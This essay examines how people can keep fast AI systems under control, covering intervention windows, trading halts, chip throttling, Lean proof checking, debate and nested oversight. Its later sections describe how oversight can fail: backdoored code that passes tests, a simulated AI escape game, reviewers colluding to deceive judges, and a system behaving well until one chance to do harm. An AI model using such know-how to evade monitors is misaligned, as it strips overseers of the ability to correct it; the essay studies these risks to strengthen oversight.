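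Traders, brokers and pilots were all at work during the three failures, so a lack of attention was not the main problem. The pilots had too many warnings rather than too few, which the observability score doesn't fully capture. Knowing which response to choose might deserve its own indicator. Three notorious failures can't show how well the indicators predict accidents, because many systems with similar scores may run for years without one. They do show that people can fail to correct a system in time even when it uses very little computing power.

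### The timing condition

If people have to prevent harm by stepping in, they fail when the intervention window, W, is too short:

W < time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Deciding what to do counts here as part of understanding. If harm builds up steadily, the window also depends on how much of it people can bear:

W = tolerable harm ÷ harm per minute

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its servers kept trading. If the firm could have survived a loss of $50 million, it had about five minutes to stop them. Staff noticed the positions almost at once and could presumably have disconnected the servers in a minute or two, but after five minutes they were still looking for the cause. A rule telling them to disconnect first and investigate later would have removed that search, the longest part of the delay.

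An AI system can be faster than its supervisors and still be under their control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why, comparing how often developers make important changes to their AI systems with how long people take to assess each change and respond. Suppose a company updates an AI agent every month but needs three months to review an update. The reviews fall further and further behind. But the company can hold back an update until the review is done, and if the agent can only read a database, no update lets it alter the records directly.

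The same reasoning applies to single actions. Wiener's warning that criticism may arrive too late concerns harm that nobody has blocked beforehand. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show too steep an angle, so the aircraft depends much less on how quickly a pilot reacts. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can work before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards work even if nobody detects it.

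Safeguards can be inadequate even when a reviewer has enough time. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the reviewer also needs usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. An organisation that depends on a system may hesitate to switch it off, even if it can. Switching off one part may also leave the rest of a harmful process running. By 2:45 pm on the day of the Flash Crash, stopping the original selling program would not have stopped other traders' programs.

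They argue from logic and do not measure how often existing limits are good enough. A speed gap is therefore a reason to test the limits, and the result of the test depends on the system.

### Trading halts

A trading halt removes the need to understand a collapse before stopping it, because the exchange chooses in advance the signal that triggers it.

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was far too short for anyone to work out what was happening. It seems to have helped by interrupting the loop in which sales caused more sales, giving buyers a chance to return. Pauses meant to give people time to respond are longer. Under rules that the SEC approved in 2012, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading across the United States for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. The rule in force during the Flash Crash, on 6 May 2010, required a 10 per cent fall in the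 Dow Jones index. The index was down just over 9 per cent at its lowest that day, so the rule did not halt trading.

A halt also protects only against problems that its signal detects. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC identifies 37 whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent. A rule that halted a stock after a move of that size would probably have missed most of Knight's unwanted trading. The number of orders would have been a better signal, since Knight's system received 212 and sent out millions. Halts also have drawbacks, because they prevent people with good reason to trade from doing so, and some people may rush to sell when they expect one.

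### Delays and reversible actions

Holding an action for a fixed time before it takes effect also gives people longer to step in. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check a payment that can't be reversed, the bank has to hold it for at least ten minutes. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest an approval step for Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, in which a person would have read each message before Tay posted it.

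A delay lets people step in only if it is long enough for them to act. The US stock exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, which protects investors from traders with faster computers but is too short for a person to react. A longer delay gives people time to check, but it doesn't reduce the work. If a bank holds 3,000 payments a day and each takes four minutes to check, it needs 200 hours of work a day, or 25 people working eight hours each. With fewer people, the bank has to let some payments through unchecked or make customers wait longer and longer. Delays are therefore most practical for actions that are rare, large or hard to undo.

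People need less warning if they can reverse an action. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels. Investors who had sold at half the earlier price had to accept the loss. Cancelling a trade can also hurt someone who has already acted on it, for instance by reselling the shares.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI security in services such as electricity and water. It recommends combining several of these measures: narrow permissions for an AI system, isolation from other systems, human approval at certain points and a way to return to an earlier state. It also proposes judging such systems partly by the time between detecting a failure and containing it. Unlike computing power, that time directly measures part of the timing condition.

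Returning a system to an earlier state helps only if that state is safe. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them. An organisation that relies on rolling back a system has to test the rollback before an emergency.

### Slowing AI chips while they run

Engineers could also give people more time to step in by slowing the chips that run an AI system. Unlike a fixed compute cap, which always applies, this method lets a chip run at full speed until someone has reason to worry. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a paper by Princeton researchers, describes how to build it. The researchers argue that a full shutdown is too drastic when nobody is sure that a system is dangerous, and that it would also stop other work on the same chip.

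Their method leaves the chip's arithmetic units alone and restricts its memory, so that the units spend more time waiting for data. The researchers propose four controls:

- Stop the chip from storing new data in part of its cache, a fast shared memory for recently used numbers.
- Delay each request to the cache.
- Limit how often the cache can reply.
- Limit how many sections of a smaller memory, close to the arithmetic units, the chip can use at once.

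These controls have been tested on a simulated NVIDIA A100, but nobody has yet built them into a real AI chip. The table shows how much the simulated chip slowed down when each control cut a resource to an eighth of normal or made a delay eight times as long.

| Control | Speed lost reading a prompt | Speed lost writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower cache requests | 3% | 80% |
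| Fewer cache replies | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer memory sections in use | 63% | 17% |

The results differ because the two tasks use memory differently. When a model reads a long prompt, it reuses the same numbers many times, so it slows down if the cache can't hold them. If a memory request is delayed, it has enough other calculations to continue with. When it writes, it does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, and every delay slows it down. An operator who wanted to slow both tasks would have to combine controls.

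The controls switch on in a single clock cycle, and the three that mainly slow reading take full effect within about 80,000 cycles, or about 57 microseconds on an A100. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error.) Most other programs tested, such as graphics and scientific software, slowed much less than the language models. The researchers assume that neither an AI system nor a human attacker can alter the controls, because no software has access to them.

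A chip that loses 80 per cent of its speed takes five times as long to finish a task. A model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would write 10, or about 450 words a minute, which is still nearly twice as fast as an average adult reads. The extra time is therefore more useful for investigating than for reading the output as it appears. If an AI agent needs ten minutes of computation to break into a payment system and someone raises the alarm after four, slowing the chip at that point gives people 30 minutes to step in instead of six.

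Slowing the chip gains less time if the agent spends much of its time waiting for something else. An agent that spends nine-tenths of its time waiting for websites to respond would take only 40 per cent longer on a chip running at a fifth of the speed. Slowing the chip also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done. If the alarm comes after 11 minutes, the agent is already inside the payment system.

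The researchers treat detection as a separate problem. They suggest that the chip itself might classify a model's behaviour, or that a trusted authority might send the chip a cryptographically signed order to slow down. The first option would depend on progress in interpretability, and in both cases a person or a machine must first recognise the danger. A similar control on Knight's servers would have done nothing until somebody read one of the 97 e-mails or reacted to the positions on the screen.

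## Can machines do the checking for people?

If computers could recognise errors, extra computing power could be used to control AI work as well as to do it. Computers recognise errors very well when people can state exactly what counts as a correct result, as in mathematics. For most other work, nobody can state this exactly, so one AI system has to judge another, which is much less reliable.

### How a computer checks a proof

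Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It works in stages:

1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. They write a proof, which can include commands such as "simplify this equation".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the chain and accepts a step only if one of its fixed rules allows it. For example, once it has accepted "A" and "if A, then B", it accepts "B". If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

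The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or how. An AI system may have guessed half the steps, and the commands may contain bugs, but the kernel still has to check every step before it accepts the proof. People therefore need to trust the kernel, a small program, instead of a model with billions of parameters.

Checking takes less computation than finding because the checker only follows a path that the searcher has already found. If a proof has 20 steps and a searcher could try ten moves at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, but checking the right one takes only 20 steps. Good mathematicians and good models search far less blindly than this, though they still abandon most of what they try.

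According to Anthropic, dozens of AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it, so the new part was the checking, which had been hard for people. Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap two months later, and he didn't publish a correct version until 1995.

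The agents' proof has 13 million lines. At the careful code-review rate of 200 lines an hour, one person would need 65,000 hours to read it, or more than 32 working years. A computer with 96 processor cores compiles and checks it in 5 hours and 52 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

The agents produced about six billion tokens. If their model had 100 billion active parameters and each core did a generous 10¹¹ operations a second, then

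writing: 6 × 10⁹ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

checking: 96 cores × 21,120 seconds × 10¹¹ operations per second = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Writing the proof would then have taken about 6,000 times as much computation as checking it. The true ratio could easily be ten times higher or lower, since both assumptions are rough.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was new mathematics. It shows that a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the millions of dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

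One person reading at an average speed would need about 3,400 working years to read those 130 billion tokens. Nobody has to read them to check the proof, because it doesn't depend on the agents' messages or failed attempts. A search a hundred times larger might have produced the same proof, which would have taken no more work to check.

### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what people meant. If somebody wrote Fermat's Last Theorem so that a could be zero, it would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is harder to notice. If the conditions required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would accept a proof even though no number meets them. Lean also has conventions that surprise newcomers, such as treating 1 ÷ 0 as 0.

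For Fermat's theorem this check takes minutes. The statement is one line long, and it was the only Lean code that people wrote for the project. It uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a badly chosen definition in the proof can't change its meaning. Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result has more to check. For example, the version of Ribet's theorem in the files covers only the cases the proof needed.

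The Navier–Stokes statement is harder to check because it depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and what counts as a solution. The official problem also has four versions. OpenAI proved versions C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A reader who saw only a headline might think the proof also covered a fluid with no outside force, which is a different theorem.

In a 2025 forum discussion in the Lean community, someone asked Auguste Poiroux how his team knew that an AI agent's formal statements were right. He replied that they had checked the critical ones by hand.

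The checking software can fail too. The security company Trail of Bits found a way to make Lean display a very short bogus proof of Fermat's theorem as correct. The bug appeared when a program requested a one-character piece of a text at an extremely distant position. Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction like this. If P is true, then "P or Fermat's theorem" is true, and if P is also false, Fermat's theorem must be true.

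The bug was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the trick works only if a proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, and the list for this one showed that it relied on the compiler. Developers fixed the more serious part of the bug within about three hours and the rest within five days.

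Anthropic's proof relies on only three assumptions, the same ones that Lean's main library uses. While the agents worked, their software checked each theorem separately and assumed the theorems it depended on, so two theorems could have relied on each other. The team therefore rebuilt everything as a single project. An outside tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference file and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. A second kernel, which other programmers had written in a different language, also accepted the proof.

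### Correct but not understood

A proof can pass all these checks without anyone understanding it. Two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess its own work, and Claude described the proof as "not readable as mathematics". The files have no comments, about a fifth of the lines duplicate material elsewhere in the project, and one basic result appears in more than 300 places. Moving to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files individually. People would probably need AI to maintain a proof like this as well as to write it.

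Many mathematicians think that such proofs miss the point of their work. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Terence Tao posted on his blog. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The signatories argue that AI companies announce solutions too quickly for that, and that the rapid mass production of true-or-false answers could damage the field.

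Tim Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that there is a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he writes that mathematicians differ and that some, including him, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects the objections to look less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and that groups of mathematicians can work out what an AI's proof means afterwards. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving academic credit for explanations that show where an idea comes from, much as mathematicians have for proofs.

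The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) now tests authors' understanding directly by requiring a video for every paper submitted to its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author must appear on screen and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

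Unlike a proof checker, this test takes people's time. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and lists 1,665 for 2027. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch them all, and the committee limits authors to five papers each. Reviewers may use AI to help check correctness, but not to replace their own judgement.

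A correct result is often enough for human control. An engineer can use a verified formula without following its proof. Understanding matters more when the question may be wrong. Wiener's factory owner would have gone bankrupt even with a computer-checked proof that his schedule produced the most bottles possible.

### Letting two AI systems argue

No kernel can check whether a business plan is sound or a summary is fair. The general problem of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise systems more capable than themselves is called scalable oversight. One proposal, from 2018, is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that a debater defending a false answer has to make a false claim somewhere, and that its opponent will show it to the judge.

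In the simplest case, two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 payments, and the judge has no time to add them up:

1. The judge asks each system for the totals of the first and second halves.
2. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half.
3. The judge repeats the question for that half, and then for half of that.
4. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single payment, and the judge looks it up.

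The judge checks one payment instead of 1,024. A million payments would take 20 rounds, so the judge's work grows much more slowly than the computation. Most arguments don't divide this neatly, and the judge may also get the final check wrong.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Suppose the first rate is 20 per cent and the second 10 per cent. A false claim then survives one round at most 30 per cent of the time, and five independent rounds about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). More rounds help much less if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time. With more rounds, the person also rejects more true claims. If they wrongly reject a true claim in 10 per cent of rounds, 41 per cent of true claims will fail at least one of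 the five.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Consultancy is closer to how most people use AI now, since they read one model's answer and decide whether to accept it. In earlier studies, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

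*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), an experiment with human judges, also recorded what the judges believed beforehand, because a judge who already knew the answer would otherwise make debate look effective.

| What the judges were given | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Related subtopics, to test whether the benefit carried over | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
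| One expert arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no real effect. Only the first row is reasonably good evidence of an effect. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but a p-value of 1.0 gives no support for that. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 80 to 92 judgements each. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Even after a debate, the judges were wrong about 42 per cent of the time.

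The same work found no such correction when weaker AI models were the judges. This matters because judging debates takes human time, and a company with thousands of agents would want AI to judge most of them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to AI judges. It used debate to score a stronger model's answers for training, and its critic acted more like a checker than an advocate. That may explain part of the difference, but nobody can yet assume that a result for human judges holds for AI judges.

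### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

How well oversight works should depend on how far the overseer is behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to get around it:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one secret killer by discussion and voting.
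- In Debate, the Guard is the judge and the debaters are the Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its ordinary tests but fail on an input the Houdini chooses, and the Guard must not flag it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

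Many language models played each role, and Engels and colleagues turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) ÷ 400))

If the two sides have equal scores, the Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the Guard is 400 points behind, its chance is about 9 per cent. The researchers also compared each model's scores in the games with its score for general ability.

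Greater general ability helped the two sides by different amounts. In Debate, better models made better judges but not more successful debaters. In Mafia, detection improved faster than deception. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, Houdinis improved quickly with ability and Guards hardly at all. The Houdinis improved because they were more likely to write a faulty program that worked, not because they hid the faults better.

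If one large gap is too much for an overseer, several small ones might not be. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. In one of the paper's examples, the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the game favours the Guard by 200 points when the two are equally able. The formula then gives

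| Steps | Gap per step | Chance of success per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are slightly better than one, but further steps make things worse because each adds another chance to fail. Chains help more in games that favour the Guard more strongly.

For the four real games, Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates for nested oversight across a general gap of 400 points:

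| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, which makes Debate's lead less impressive. For comparison, the paper cites a US safety standard for nuclear reactors that allows less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

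These games differ greatly from real supervision. A model that role-plays an escape in a story might not be able to escape in reality, and the hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. Real Guards can also have advantages that the games leave out, such as narrow permissions or a delay before an action takes effect. These results are better evidence that the type of task matters than that any real system has a 10 per cent chance of staying under control.

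### Who checks the reviewer?

If an AI does the checking, people have to trust the reviewer instead of the system that did the work. For a computer-checked proof, they only have to trust the kernel, the program that verifies the proof, and they can read its code. But an AI reviewer is a large model that nobody fully understands, and adding a second AI to check the first raises the same problem.

Two reviewers may also miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. But if half of the faults each one misses are ones that no copy of the model can detect, two copies together still miss slightly more than 5 per cent, and ten do little better. Copies of one model seem likely to share some misses of this kind.

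The Fermat project gives some evidence that copies can correct each other. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false statement because it had argued about a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. That evening, an agent objected to a second false statement that a reviewer had passed, and the reviewer found its own mistake. These examples include only errors that were caught, so they don't show how many were missed. Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove a false statement in this project, but a team of agents writing a business plan has no such protection.

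AI systems might also collude, which would be worse than sharing a blind spot. Debate assumes that the two sides oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. An AI reviewer might likewise collude with a copy of itself by approving work it should reject. If reviewers collude, adding more of them makes people more confident without making them safer.

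Supporters of AI oversight can reply that people don't have to trust the reviewers completely. An organisation can use reviewers from different developers or, better still, reviewers that use different methods. The agent that calculated the doubtful case used a different method from the agent that had argued about it, and the second kernel was a different program. People can also audit a random sample of approved work, without telling the reviewers in advance which work they will check. An audit can be slow and thorough because it covers few cases.

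If an auditor finds no faults in a random sample, the sample size needed for 95 per cent confidence is roughly

number of cases to audit = 3 ÷ highest tolerable error rate

To show that a reviewer wrongly approves fewer than 1 case in 1,000, people have to audit about 3,000 cases and find nothing wrong. At an hour each, that is a year and a half of work for one person. The number of audits needed is almost the same whether the agents handle a hundred thousand cases or a hundred million, so on this measure people can keep up with a much faster system. But at the same error rate, a thousand times as many cases means a thousand times as many errors. Where a single error would be a disaster, the tolerable error rate has to fall as the number of cases rises, so people have to audit more cases.

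Audits also depend on auditors recognising a fault when they see one, which is realistic for payments but much less so for research at the limit of what experts understand. Audits work badly against a system that behaves well until it has one opportunity to do serious harm, because samples taken before then contain no bad behaviour.

### What total compute leaves out

Suppose two companies each use 10²² FLOP to run agents that write software. The second uses another 10²² FLOP on independent AI reviewers, which catch most of the serious faults. By total compute, the second company looks twice as dangerous, although people have more control over what it releases. A strict limit on total compute would also give a developer near the limit a reason to cut the reviewers first.

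The total can also fail to reflect a good check because the check takes so little computing. By the earlier estimate, verifying the Fermat proof added less than 0.02 per cent to the computation. The total would be practically the same without the check, even though only the check shows that the 13 million lines, which nobody has read, prove the theorem.

Counting the computation used for review separately would help only a little. In Debate, a more capable judge did better, so using computation to improve the judge is probably worthwhile. But in Backdoor Code, a more capable Guard was hardly any better at finding faults. A company could also report a large amount of computation by running a thousand copies of one reviewer, all with the same blind spot. It would be more useful to report what share of known faults the reviewers catch and whether anyone outside the company has tested those reviewers.
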